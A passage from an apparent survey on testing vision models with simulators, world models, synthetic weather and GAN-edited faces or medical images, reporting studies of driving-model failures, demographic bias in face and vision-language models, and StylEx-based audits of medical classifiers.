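How realistic a simulation must be depends on the conclusion drawn from it, as Veeravasarapu, Hota and colleagues (2015) argued in *Simulations for Validation of Vision Systems*. They examined the assumption, used to detect changes in video, that a change in lighting preserves the dark-to-bright order of pixels within a small patch. A correlation of 1 would mean the order was fully preserved. Simulated and real scenes gave similar values by day (0.67 and 0.65), in fog (0.46 and 0.54) and at night (0.24 and 0.26), and the ranking of the three conditions was the same in both. At the edges of shadows, however, the simulation gave 0.09 and real video 0.60. The simulator could therefore be used to rank these conditions, but it would badly mislead someone studying shadows.

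Such a mismatch can lead a tester to report a failure that does not happen on the real road. In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) ran one steering model on a 450-meter street in Munich and in two simulated versions of it, three times each. The model completed every run on the real street. In CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, it left the road twice and crashed once, each time within the first quarter of the route.

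The other version kept CARLA's map but generated its camera images with Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from recorded images as a cloud of soft colored blobs that a program can draw from new viewpoints. The steering model completed all three runs, but it was outside the expected driving corridor at 67.3% of the measured positions, compared with none on the real street. The experiment used only one street and an old steering design from 2016, but it shows that a simulation can correctly predict whether a car will finish a route while misrepresenting how it drives along the way.

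Photorealism may not be enough either. *FlowSim* (2026) points out that rendered frames must also produce the same internal representation in the driving model as real camera data. *RECAST* (2026) notes that researchers usually check reconstructions close to the recorded viewpoints, while a test may send the car elsewhere. Testers must also be able to change one thing at a time in counterfactual tests. *DecoupleGS* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the fixed background from the vehicles, so that a vehicle can move without altering the street.

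Editing recorded frames avoids the need to build a scene. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took real frames with a pedestrian near the car's path and either erased the pedestrian or darkened the image to resemble night. They ran six recent driving models on the original and edited frames. On average, every model's planned path changed more when the image was darkened than when the pedestrian was erased. They also set the car's input speed to values at which it would need to react. In 787 cases, the path planned without the pedestrian came within a meter of where the pedestrian would be. Including the pedestrian in the image led to genuine avoidance in only 15 of these cases (1.9%).

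The models produced single plans and could not correct them as the car moved. Some response to darkness is defensible, since a careful driver might also plan differently at night, but barely responding to a pedestrian is not. SimLingo, the only model trained in CARLA, moved its path toward the pedestrian in 32 scenes and away in 13. Yang, Huang and colleagues attribute part of its behavior to the difference between simulated and real images.

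### Learned world models

Robot researchers still use conventional simulators to change one attribute of a scene at a time. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), for instance, tests robot-control models by varying the light's color, direction, highlights and shadows separately. Other researchers have begun to replace the simulator with a world model, a neural network that predicts the next camera image from the current image and the robot's action.

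World models can rank robot-control models well. Scores from *RoboWorld* (2026) correlated at 0.989 with a real-robot leaderboard across eight control models, and *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.877 with real success rates. The absolute scores are less reliable. Both *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) and *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that robots did better in the world model than in reality. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a comparison world model instead underrated the three strongest control models by 12 to 18 percentage points, although it was compared with a conventional simulator rather than real robots.

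A world model can produce a good ranking and still predict the wrong failures. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested whether world models predict the stage of a task at which a real robot fails. One model, Ctrl, had an error of 0.40 for collecting clothes but 0.83 for sweeping trash. World models also lack the separate entries of a scene description, so a tester who wants different lighting has to edit the starting image, which again risks unintended edits.

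### How realistic is synthetic weather?

Simulation is useful for testing the effects of weather because real test images are scarce. Foggy Driving, a collection cited by *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), has only 101 images. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) rendered the same drone scenes in clear and bad weather, so differences in scene content could not explain a drop in accuracy. Snow and fog made the detectors miss many more drones but hardly affected the rate of false detections. *FogDrive* (2026) offers CARLA scenes at three fog densities, with the warning that results need checking against real fog.

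In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) measured how realistic such changes look. They added fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 clear-day road photographs, using two rule-based programs and four generative image editors. Three vision-language models judged whether each result looked convincing and preserved the scene. Of the images from the best editor, Alibaba's Qwen, 94.8% passed, compared with only 26.3% from the better rule-based program. The rule-based programs did best with fog, which passed 62% to 64% of the time, while one program's snow passed only 3.3% of the time.

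No people checked these verdicts, and the three judge models gave different results. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 43.8% of the altered images, while the other two each accepted over 70%. Gemini also accepted 99.4% of real bad-weather photographs, more than either of the others, so it may have detected artifacts that they missed. The judges rejected some real photographs of rain and snow, perhaps because the weather in them was mild. A generator that exaggerates the weather could therefore score as well as real photographs do.

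For a counterfactual test, the reasons for rejection matter more than the overall scores. Poor realism was the only reason for 97.5% of the rejections of the better rule-based program's outputs, while altered scene content was the only reason for two-thirds of the rejections of Qwen's. Simple rules thus tend to leave artifacts, while generative editors tend to make unintended changes.

### Combinations and missing controls

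Even a perfectly realistic engine would be too slow to test every combination of factors. PUG: ImageNet changed one factor at a time, so it needed only 122 images for each of its 724 object models. Rendering every combination of its 64 backgrounds, seven sizes, nine textures, 18 camera angles, 18 object angles and seven light levels would require about 9.1 million images per object model, or 6.6 billion in all. At one second per image on 64 graphics processors, rendering them would take more than three years.

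Changing one factor at a time misses failures that occur only when two factors change together. ResNet-18 usually recognized the orange in *3DB* at double zoom, but not when it was also in front of one sunlit mountain scene. *Do large language vision models understand 3D shapes?* (Eppel, 2024) found a similar interaction in vision-language models, which could match a shape after its orientation or material changed, but did poorly compared with people when both changed. A search policy can focus on combinations likely to cause failures, but if it finds none, untested combinations may still fail.

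The supply of 3D models also limits these experiments. *3DB*'s coffee experiment used a single mug, and *FogDrive* has three sizes of four-wheeled vehicle. AlexNet did poorly on new objects after retraining, which shows that a few 3D models may not represent their categories well.

Finally, an engine can vary only the attributes that someone has thought of and expressed as numbers. Leclerc and colleagues could test for coffee because they had noticed the problem with the mug's contents and could write a formula for the liquid's appearance. It is much harder to write one for the apparent age of a face. Generators trained on photographs can change such attributes, but without the exact control that a scene description provides.

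## Audits with generated faces

If a GAN has learned to generate faces of all ages, a tester can make a face look older by finding the direction in the GAN's latent space that changes apparent age, without writing a formula for it. Researchers were auditing face classifiers this way by 2019, after earlier tests on photographs had found that commercial systems made more errors on darker-skinned women than on other groups.

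### Fitting a direction to an attribute

The GAN generates a face, G(z), from the face's latent coordinates, z, also called its latent vector. To find the direction for an attribute such as a beard, the tester needs latent vectors for faces with and without beards. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, obtained theirs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. They trained an encoder, a network that estimates a photograph's latent vector, and for each attribute they inferred 800 vectors from photographs with it and 800 from photographs without it. They then used a linear classifier to find the flat boundary that best separated the two sets.

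The direction d perpendicular to that boundary leads from faces without the attribute to faces with it. The image G(z + i·d) therefore shows more beard as i rises from 0 to 1 and less as i falls from 0 to −1. For a continuous attribute such as age, a linear regression can replace the boundary, and d is then the direction in which the predicted age rises fastest.

### Why directions overlap

The boundary picks up everything that differs between the two sets of faces. If most of the long-haired faces are women's, moving a face in the direction for long hair will also make it look more feminine.

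Two latent coordinates are enough to show the problem. Suppose the hair-length score rises fastest along n_h = (1, 0) and the femininity score along n_g = (0.6, 0.8), both vectors of length 1. Moving a face one unit along n_h raises its hair score by 1, but it also raises its femininity score by

n_h · n_g = (1 × 0.6) + (0 × 0.8) = 0.6

Orthogonalization subtracts the part of n_h that lies along n_g:

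v = n_h − 0.6·n_g = (0.64, −0.48)

Now v · n_g = 0.384 − 0.384 = 0, so moving along v does not change the femininity score. But it raises the hair score by only 0.64, so raising that score by a full unit requires the longer step (1, −0.75), which has length 1.25. If the overlap were 0.95 instead of 0.6, the step would be 3.2 units long. The more two attributes overlap, the farther the tester has to move a face to change one without the other, and the more likely the face is to end up in a region that the generator renders badly.

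In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) applied this correction to several attributes at once. It stopped edits that shortened a person's hair from also making the face more masculine. The skin-color direction hardly changed because it was already nearly perpendicular to the others. The correction covers only attributes with a fitted direction.

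In *Which Style Makes Me Attractive?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) protected parts of the image without naming attributes. They calculated how the pixels respond to small movements in latent space, then kept the movements that alter one region, such as the mouth, and leave the rest nearly unchanged. When they reshaped the outline of a face, the change became smaller with each added restriction. An auditor who adds many restrictions to isolate an edit may get one too weak to change a prediction.

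### Makeup, beards and smiles

Denton and colleagues trained a classifier on CelebA to detect smiles, and it reached 89.3% accuracy. To test it, they generated random faces with a GAN, moved each by one unit along an attribute's direction, and counted how many predictions changed. The same GAN produced both the starting and the edited faces, so the starting faces already served as the reconstruction control.

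| Edit | Unsmiling faces relabeled "smiling" | Smiling faces relabeled "not smiling" |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 16.3% | 1.7% |
| Heavy makeup | 12.4% | 1.6% |
| No beard | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| Younger | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| Stubble | 2.2% | 11.8% |
| Goatee | 0.9% | 12.4% |

The classifier's errors on real photographs fit most of this pattern. It wrongly reported a smile on 17.5% of unsmiling people with lipstick and 12.1% of those without. It missed 13.0% of smiles on people with goatees, compared with 6.7% on other people. The results for age are less clear. When faces were made younger, the classifier stopped labeling some of them "smiling", yet in real photographs it missed fewer smiles among young people (6.5%) than among older people (8.2%).

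The makeup direction sometimes also lengthened the hair or removed a beard, even though the researchers had balanced the photographs by CelebA's "Male" label when fitting it. The classifier may have been responding to any of these changes, so the 12.4% can't be attributed to makeup alone. The direction for high cheekbones changed the mouth itself, so the researchers drew no conclusion about bias from it. They found these problems by inspecting the images and left a study with human raters for later work.

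### Hair length or skin tone?

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial gender classifiers on portraits of members of parliament from African and Scandinavian countries and found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues wanted to know whether skin tone caused those errors. Almost none of the light-skinned women in the portraits had short hair, so the difference in error rates between skin tones could partly reflect hair length.

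Their remedy was to generate grids of eight matched faces, covering every combination of two skin tones, two hair lengths and two genders. They first had people rate 5,000 random faces from StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, and fitted latent-space directions to the ratings. For each of the 1,000 grids, a program moved a random latent vector to a point where all three attributes were neutral, then stepped from there to the eight combinations.

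People then rated all 8,000 faces for gender, facial hair, skin color, age, makeup, smiling, hair length and how fake they looked, with five raters for each question. Both rounds together took 520,000 ratings and roughly ten hours, and cost about $6,200 at 1.2 cents per rating. When the ratings differed from what the generator was supposed to produce, the researchers used the ratings. In one grid, for example, raters saw a man where the generator was supposed to have produced a woman. The researchers discarded fake-looking and ambiguous faces, and then children and teenagers, which left 5,335 faces.

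The researchers tested two ResNet-50 models, one trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a dataset meant to be better balanced. They left out commercial systems because companies can change them without notice. On the parliamentary portraits, both models did much worse on dark-skinned women, as commercial systems had.

The grids gave a different picture. The models still made more errors on women than on men, and more on short-haired women than on long-haired ones, but changing the skin tone had no consistent effect. To allow for differences that remained between the matched faces, the researchers fitted a logistic regression,

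log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ βⱼxⱼ

where p is the probability that the classifier gets a face wrong and xⱼ is 1 if the raters saw characteristic j and 0 if they did not. Each βⱼ estimates the effect of one characteristic with the others held fixed. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all had significant effects, while the effect of skin color was negligible.

The two methods lead to different repairs. An engineer relying on the portraits would add dark-skinned women to the training data, while one relying on the grids would add short-haired women and long-haired men of every race, along with more children and teenagers.

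The null result for skin tone could have come from an unintended edit. When the generator turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman, it tended to add earrings. The earrings may have helped the classifiers label these women correctly, hiding an effect of skin tone. The researchers noticed the earrings only after the rating was finished, so the regression could not control for them.

The commercial systems were never tested on the grids, so the results don't clear them of bias. Even if hair length explains the errors, a classifier that fails on short-haired women will fail more often on any group of women in which short hair is common. Photographs of the people a system will be used on are better than generated faces for measuring each group's error rate.

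### Whether two faces match

A face-recognition system decides whether two pictures show the same person, but that question has no factual answer when neither person exists. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, used human consensus as the answer. They generated 600 matched faces of Black, East Asian and white men and women from 100 starting points, then made 16 more versions of each face by varying pose, lighting, age or expression. They assembled 12,000 pairs showing versions of the same face and 36,000 showing versions of different faces. Nine people judged each pair, and the researchers used the average of the middle five judgments to decide whether it counted as a match.

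The three public research models tested were most accurate on white faces. When the pose varied, one of them did much worse on Black women than on other groups, and when age varied, all three did worst on Black men. This is compatible with the finding about skin tone because recognizing individuals is a different task, and the race edits could change facial features as well as skin.

A generator that drew Black faces with too little variety could also have caused such a gap, because different generated people would look alike. The raters found pairs about equally similar in every group, which is some evidence against this. But people recognize faces from their own group more easily, and Liang and colleagues could not ensure that their raters came from different parts of the world. They also fitted the race and gender directions to labels from an automatic classifier. The 2020 study had used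 human ratings instead, because a classifier's own biases can affect the edits.

### What raters can and cannot repair

Ratings make an imperfect generator usable because the tester can relabel an image when an edit misses its target, and can record and adjust for unintended changes. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, which probably explains why long hair did not make the classifiers worse on men. A regression can separate the effects of hair length and beards only if enough long-haired men without beards remain and the two effects are roughly additive. Effects are not always additive; in the same data, the gap between the sexes was fairly steady among adults but different for children and the elderly.

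Raters report only on the features they are asked about, which is why they missed the earrings. Once researchers notice such a feature, they can add it to the questionnaire and find a separate latent direction for it. Artifacts that only a classifier can detect are harder to deal with, because people can't discard the affected faces as they can faces that look fake. Comparing two generated faces cancels the effect of these artifacts only if both faces contain them equally. A GAN trained mostly on white faces, as StyleGAN2 was, might leave stronger artifacts in dark-skinned faces, and raters would be unable to tell.

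### The dispute over editing race and gender

Denton and colleagues cite critics, including the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who reject the idea of a racial counterfactual altogether because they think it misunderstands how race works in society. If being Black consists partly in how other people have treated someone, there is no white version of the same person for a picture to show.

They responded by editing only visible features. They argue that a beard may correlate with gender, but it neither makes someone a man nor follows from being one. They refused to edit CelebA's "Male" attribute and advised others against such edits. The attribute divides everyone into two classes and reflects the narrow range of gender expression among Hollywood celebrities. Gender still entered their experiment, however, because the makeup direction sometimes removed beards.

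Balakrishnan and colleagues edited gender but limited what they claimed about it. They point out that a synthetic face has no gender identity, just as Michelangelo's *David* has none, although onlookers readily call the statue male. They measure whether a classifier agrees with onlookers about a face's gender.

That answer seems sufficient when the question is how a model responds to appearance, because appearance is all the model receives. The critics' point still applies when a model's reaction to darker skin is taken to show how it treats Black people. How it treats them also depends on hair, clothing and surroundings, which the edit deliberately keeps the same.

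### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about a picture, so an auditor can ask it what salary a person should get as well as whether the person is smiling. An early audit, *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024), examined CLIP, an older model that scores how well a picture matches a text. It used synthetic faces to compare CLIP's scores for descriptions taken from social psychology. Facial expression affected the scores more than age did, and lighting affected them as much as age. Changes in expression had the most extreme effects on scores for Black women's faces.

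Newer audits edit real photographs. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 48 pictures of people at work in six occupations. They told Google's image editor to change only the face, and made ten versions of each picture to cover five racial groups and two genders. All ten versions are edits, so the researchers never compared an edited picture with an untouched one. The models they tested included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025.

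When a model had to pick the higher earner from two versions of the same photograph, it tended to choose men and rarely chose Black women. It tended to choose women when asked whom a user would feel more comfortable approaching. For income, Gemini's choices between two groups deviated from an even split by 43 percentage points on average, where 50 would mean that the model always chose the same group. Such figures exaggerate the practical effect. The pictures differ only in the face and the model has to pick one, so even a faint preference can decide every choice.

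Asking about one picture at a time is closer to real use. In these tests, the models still estimated higher salaries for men than for women, and lower salaries for most other racial groups than for white people. In a further test, where the models recommended a salary from a portrait and a short biography, the size and sometimes the direction of the racial gaps varied with the occupation. The gaps were largest for chief executives.

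Chen and colleagues also compared Gemini's answers on the edited pictures with its answers on an earlier collection of uncontrolled photographs. They measured how far the salary answers for each group diverged from the overall pattern. For Middle Eastern faces, the divergence was 25.8 on the uncontrolled photographs and 2.1 on the edited ones. Clothing and background may explain much of that difference, as hair length did for the parliamentary portraits, although the two collections also show different people. Uncontrolled photographs can also understate a bias. For education answers about Black faces, the divergence was 2.5 on the uncontrolled photographs and 4.9 on the edited ones. The researchers concede that their edits may have altered apparent age, expression or hair, and do not claim to have isolated race from everything people associate with it.

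In *Cultural Counterfactuals*, Howard, Su and Fraser (2026) kept the person the same and changed the setting. They generated portraits of imaginary people and used an image editor to place each person in real photographs of, for example, a mosque, a church and a synagogue. They used real photographs because their generator had put Christian crosses on mosques. This produced almost 60,000 images, which they used to test eight models that anyone can download.

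In one prompt, the user had just hired the person pictured for a tech job in San Francisco and asked what to pay them. The background should make no difference, but Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL suggested $5,300 more than average for the same person in a German setting and $5,100 less in a Brazilian one. All five models that could usually identify the country suggested below-average pay in Brazilian and South African settings. Several models also suggested lower rents for people in poor surroundings, so they may be estimating a person's wealth and adjusting every sum of money to match, rather than simply penalizing the poor.

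Other prompts asked the models to complete a sentence about why the person had been arrested. Of the answers about making weapons of mass destruction, 34.2% concerned someone pictured in a mosque. Such stereotyped themes made up only 3.5% of the answers to that prompt. Refusals also distort the comparison, since one model, InternVL3-8B, declined to answer for 93% of people in rich settings but only 79% of those in poor ones.

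Howard and colleagues also checked whether each model could recognize the settings, since a model that cannot tell Morocco from Germany may look fair only because it missed the cue. LLaVA-v1.6 named the right country 23% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Google's Gemma 3 recognized most settings, and its descriptions of a person changed almost completely from one setting to the next. But they changed just as much when it was asked about the same picture twice, so chance may explain much of the difference between settings.

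## Searching a GAN's style space, with experts naming what it finds

In the face audits, researchers started with a list of attributes and fitted a latent direction to each one. A tester can also work in the opposite order, using a program to change the generator's internal coordinates one at a time and record which changes affect the target model's score. People then work out how each coordinate that affects the score changes the picture. One such search found that a model testing for anemia used eyeliner as a cue. The method works only if each coordinate controls a single recognizable attribute, which is roughly true in StyleGAN2's style space.

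### StyleSpace

In StyleGAN2, a small network converts a list of random numbers, z, into a second list, w, and each layer of the image generator computes its own style coordinates from w. A style coordinate scales one channel, a grid of numbers that records where some visual pattern, such as a hair texture, appears in the picture. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) named the space of these coordinates StyleSpace in *StyleSpace Analysis*. In a generator of large face images, w has 512 numbers and StyleSpace has 9,088 coordinates. Of these coordinates, 3,040 are used only to convert the channels into colors, and they affect the whole picture.

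To compare the three sets of coordinates, Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces and had automatic classifiers label attributes such as gray hair and lipstick. They computed two scores, each with a maximum of 1. Disentanglement is high if each coordinate captures at most one attribute, and completeness is high if each attribute depends on at most one coordinate. StyleSpace scored highest on both, with 0.75 for disentanglement and 0.87 for completeness, compared with 0.54 and 0.57 for w and 0.31 and 0.21 for the random numbers z. The scores cover only the 31 attributes that were common enough to analyze, and they come from the clearest examples of each.

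Wu and colleagues found 1,871 style coordinates that each consistently affected a single region of the picture, such as the hair or the mouth. Separate coordinates control whether an ear is visible, what shape it has and whether it has an earring. Balakrishnan and colleagues could have used the earring coordinate to keep unwanted earrings out of their matched faces.

Finding the coordinates for a known attribute takes only 10 to 30 example images. For each coordinate u, a program measures how many standard deviations each example lies from the average generated image, and then computes

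θ_u = |μ_u| / σ_u

where μ_u and σ_u are the mean and standard deviation of those distances over the examples. A high θ_u means that the examples all differ from the average in the same way. But a tester looking for an unknown shortcut has no examples to supply.

### Training the generator with the classifier

*Explaining in Style* (2021), by researchers at Google, introduced StylEx, a method that uses the classifier in place of examples. One obstacle was that a GAN trained only to make realistic images may omit what a particular classifier uses. For example, one of their classifiers detected diabetic macular edema, a swelling in the retina. Its signs are small and local, so a generator can leave them out and still draw a realistic retina. When the researchers trained a GAN without the classifier, it produced only retinas that the classifier labeled healthy, and changing its style coordinates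 never changed the diagnosis.

StylEx therefore trains three networks together, while the classifier C stays fixed. An encoder E converts a real image x into w. The program attaches the classifier's output C(x) to w, and the generator G computes its style coordinates from both and draws a reconstruction, x′ = G(E(x), C(x)). The discriminator D tries to tell reconstructions from real images. Training minimizes the sum

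L = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

L_adv is large when the discriminator recognizes the generated image, and L_reg is a standard StyleGAN2 term that keeps the generator's response to its coordinates smooth. L_rec measures how far x′ is from x in its pixels, in a neural network's representation of it and in the encoder's output. The classifier loss, L_cls, is new:

L_cls = Σ_y C_y(x′) · ln(C_y(x′) / C_y(x))

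where C_y is the probability of class y. Suppose the classifier gives a retina a 0.9 probability of edema. If the reconstruction loses the signs of disease and gets 0.2, the loss is 0.2·ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8·ln(0.8/0.1) = 1.36. If it gets 0.85, the loss is only 0.01. An error too small to matter in a pixel comparison thus becomes costly if it changes the diagnosis.

The classifier loss pushes the reconstruction's score toward the original's, which reduces the effect of artifacts on the comparison. But it also makes a matching score weaker evidence that the generator preserved the image's content. The generator receives the classifier's output as an input and is trained using the classifier's response to the generated image. In principle, it could match the score by adding a faint pattern that this classifier reacts to, instead of reproducing the sign of disease. The discriminator and the reconstruction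 loss make such patterns less likely but do not rule them out.

### How AttFind ranks the coordinates

After training, a search procedure called AttFind takes a set of images that the classifier does not assign to class y and looks for coordinates that push them toward y:

1. For every image x, coordinate s and direction d (up or down), AttFind draws the image with that coordinate changed and records Δ[x, s, d], the resulting change in the classifier's score for y. The score here is the logit, the value before conversion to a probability.
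2. It averages Δ over the images. If a coordinate raises the average score in both directions, AttFind discards it as inconsistent.
3. It selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average.
4. It removes every image for which that change exceeded a threshold t, because one coordinate is enough to explain the classifier's decision on it.
5. It repeats the process on the remaining images until it has M coordinates or no images are left.

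Suppose a classifier labels 100 portraits "old". Removing glasses raises the score for "young" by 3 in the 60 portraits with glasses and has no effect on the others, an average of 1.8. Thinning the frames raises it by 2.5 in the same 60, an average of 1.5. Darkening gray hair raises it by 3 in the other 40, an average of 1.2. Ranking by average effect would put both glasses coordinates before hair. With t = 2, AttFind selects the removal of glasses first and drops those 60 portraits. Thinner frames have no effect on the remaining 40, so it selects hair second.

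The removal step avoids repetition, but it can hide a second shortcut. Suppose a chest drain and its dressing each raise a classifier's score for a collapsed lung, and every image with a dressing also shows a drain. Once AttFind selects the drain and removes those images, it will never list the dressing.

### Classifiers tested

The Google researchers applied StylEx to seven classifiers, each at least 95% accurate. The classifiers distinguished cats from dogs, species of wild cat, faces by apparent gender, faces by apparent age, healthy leaves from sick ones, retinas with edema from those without, and 200 species of bird. For six of the classifiers, the researchers took 1,000 random images and measured how often changing up to ten of the top attributes reversed the classification. They compared StylEx with AttFind applied to an ordinary StyleGAN2, and with Wu and colleagues' example-based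 method.

| Classifier | Wu and colleagues | AttFind, ordinary GAN | StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Apparent age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats and dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Wild cats | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinas | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

For faces, AttFind accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and training with the classifier adds less than one percentage point. For retinas, training with the classifier accounts for all of the improvement. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten attributes rarely reversed the classification, but changing 40 reversed it in 94% of images. The comparison is a little unfair to Wu and colleagues, because their method looks for coordinates linked to a label and does not use the classifier's response.

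These percentages measure how well the coordinates control the classifier's decisions on generated images. They do not estimate how often the classifier depends on any one attribute in real photographs, because reversing a decision could take ten changes at once.

The top coordinates for leaves and retinas matched known signs of disease, while the top coordinate for age added or removed glasses. The top coordinates for cats and dogs included ear shape, pupil size and whether the mouth was open. An open mouth looks like a shortcut, since cats can open their mouths too, and dogs are presumably more likely to be panting in photographs.

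### Can people recognize the attributes?

In the first of two user studies, participants watched two animations of one attribute and then chose which of two further animations showed the same attribute. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For gender, participants were right 96% of the time with StylEx and 78% with the coordinates from Wu and colleagues' method. The figures were 98% and 85% for age, 93% and 65% for cats and dogs, and 92% and 91% for leaves.

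In the second study, other participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the top age coordinate. The descriptions all shared a word for all but one of the StylEx coordinates, compared with fewer than half of the coordinates from the older method.

The second study used only images of faces, cats and dogs, which anyone can describe. Participants were asked for only the most prominent change, so they had no reason to report a fainter one, even if it affected the classifier's output.

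### A panel examines medical images

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023; published in *eBioMedicine* in 2024) applied StylEx to eight medical classifiers. Three classifiers used photographs of the outside of the eye to detect cataracts, low hemoglobin or poorly controlled blood sugar. Three used photographs of the retina to predict sex, smoking or high blood pressure. The other two used chest X-rays, one to predict whether anything was abnormal and the other to predict whether the patient was Black.

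The researchers replaced AttFind's repeated removal of images with a simpler filter. Of the 5,952 style coordinates, they discarded 2,048 from the first two layers, which tended to produce coarse and unrealistic changes. They raised and lowered each of the others by four standard deviations and kept those that often changed the predicted probability by more than 0.15. If a coordinate is normally distributed, fewer than 1 in 30,000 images lie four standard deviations above the average, so a coordinate can pass because the classifier reacts to an exaggerated version of an attribute. Three to nine coordinates passed for each classifier, 42 in all.

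The panel had time to discuss only 15 of the 42. A specialist chose those 15 for being visually clear, different from one another and physiologically plausible. Selecting for plausibility makes sense when looking for new medical signs, but it could exclude a shortcut that has nothing to do with the body.

Seven people examined the chest X-rays and eight examined the eye photographs. They included doctors, machine learning engineers, epidemiologists and a specialist in how people use computers. For each coordinate, they watched five animated images in which the attribute grew and shrank, and they could see how the prediction changed. The doctors first described the visible change, and the social scientists then added possible explanations. Everyone reviewed the notes and searched the literature before a group discussion, in which members did not have to agree.

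Several of the coordinates matched signs that doctors already knew. Spokes of cloudiness in the lens raised the predicted probability of a cataract, and an enlarged left side of the heart raised the probability of an abnormal X-ray. In the retina, narrower arteries raised the probability of high blood pressure, and wider veins raised the probability of smoking. Less visible blood vessels on the white of the eye raised the probability of low hemoglobin. These matches make it less likely that the generator merely learned meaningless patterns that fool the classifier. The blood pressure result is an especially useful check because its labels came from measurements, not from anyone looking at the arteries.

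The panel traced other attributes to social conditions or to the way the data were collected:

| Change in the image | Effect on the prediction | Panel's suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Thicker eyeliner | Low hemoglobin more likely | Makeup use and low hemoglobin are both linked to sex and age |
| Darker X-ray | Abnormality more likely | Bedside X-rays of sicker patients vary more in exposure |
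| Thicker pale ring around the cornea | High blood sugar less likely | The ring is common in older people, and the screening program had referred its sickest patients elsewhere |
| Higher collarbones | Black patient less likely | Collarbones appear higher in bedside X-rays, which were more common for white patients in these data |
| Larger upper lungs | Black patient less likely | Enlarged lungs suggest chronic lung disease, for which Black patients may get less screening |

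The evidence supports some explanations better than others. The researchers had also trained the hemoglobin classifier to predict sex, and thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability that the patient was female. For the ring around the cornea, they checked how blood sugar and diabetic eye disease varied with age in the dataset, and the pattern supported the panel's explanation.

The collarbones were harder to explain. In this dataset, bedside X-rays made up 68.9% of Black patients' images and 75.9% of white patients'. That could account for the result, but the researchers say a complete explanation needs further work. The panel had expected Black patients to have more bedside X-rays, because hospitals admit them more often, and that would have produced the opposite effect. The example shows that experts can usually find some reason for an association once they know its direction.

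Even the description of a change can be uncertain. The study's results section describes the darker X-rays as overexposed, while its abstract says underexposure raised the predicted probability of abnormality. A hospital trying to fix the problem would need to know which is correct.

Lang and colleagues present the explanations as hypotheses and did not test them by retraining the classifiers. They meant to study only classifiers with an AUC of about 0.8 or more, but four of the eight fell below that, including those for blood sugar (0.70) and smoking (0.71). An attribute that changes a weak classifier's prediction is still informative about that classifier, but it is poor evidence of a new sign of disease.

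### Dermatologists examine skin cancer classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, audited five systems that distinguish melanoma from benign skin lesions that resemble it. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the work in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. Two of the systems, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, were smartphone apps for the public. DeepDerm was a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier, trained on the original data. ModelDerm 2018 was an earlier version of a system later approved for use in Europe, and SIIM-ISIC was a smaller version of the model that won a 2020 competition.

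Instead of StylEx, the researchers adapted an older method, Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, in which a GAN receives an image and a target score and redraws the image so that the classifier gives it roughly that score. The GAN is also trained to recover the original from the altered version. For each of the five systems, the researchers trained one generator on a collection of ordinary photographs and another on a collection of dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument.

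For each lesion, the generator made one version that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Comparing two generated versions cancels the artifacts they share. However, many attributes can change at once, whereas StylEx changes one coordinate at a time.

Two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, first rejected images with visible artifacts. The researchers kept only lesions whose images had passed for all five systems, 92 from the photographs and 100 from the dermoscopic collection. The dermatologists then examined the resulting pairs without knowing which system had produced a pair or which version it had labeled malignant. For the first 100 pairs, they described the differences in their own words. The researchers grouped these descriptions into a menu of terms, which the dermatologists used for the remaining pairs and could add to. Twenty pairs took about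 half an hour, so all 960 would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours.

Many of the cues were medically sound. The most common difference for every system was lesion darkness, and the classifiers generally rated darker lesions as more malignant, as dermatologists do. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which it had never been trained on. DeepDerm and both apps also responded to irregular pigment networks. Lesions with more colors usually got more malignant predictions, and SIIM-ISIC in particular responded to a blue-white veil, a recognized sign of melanoma.

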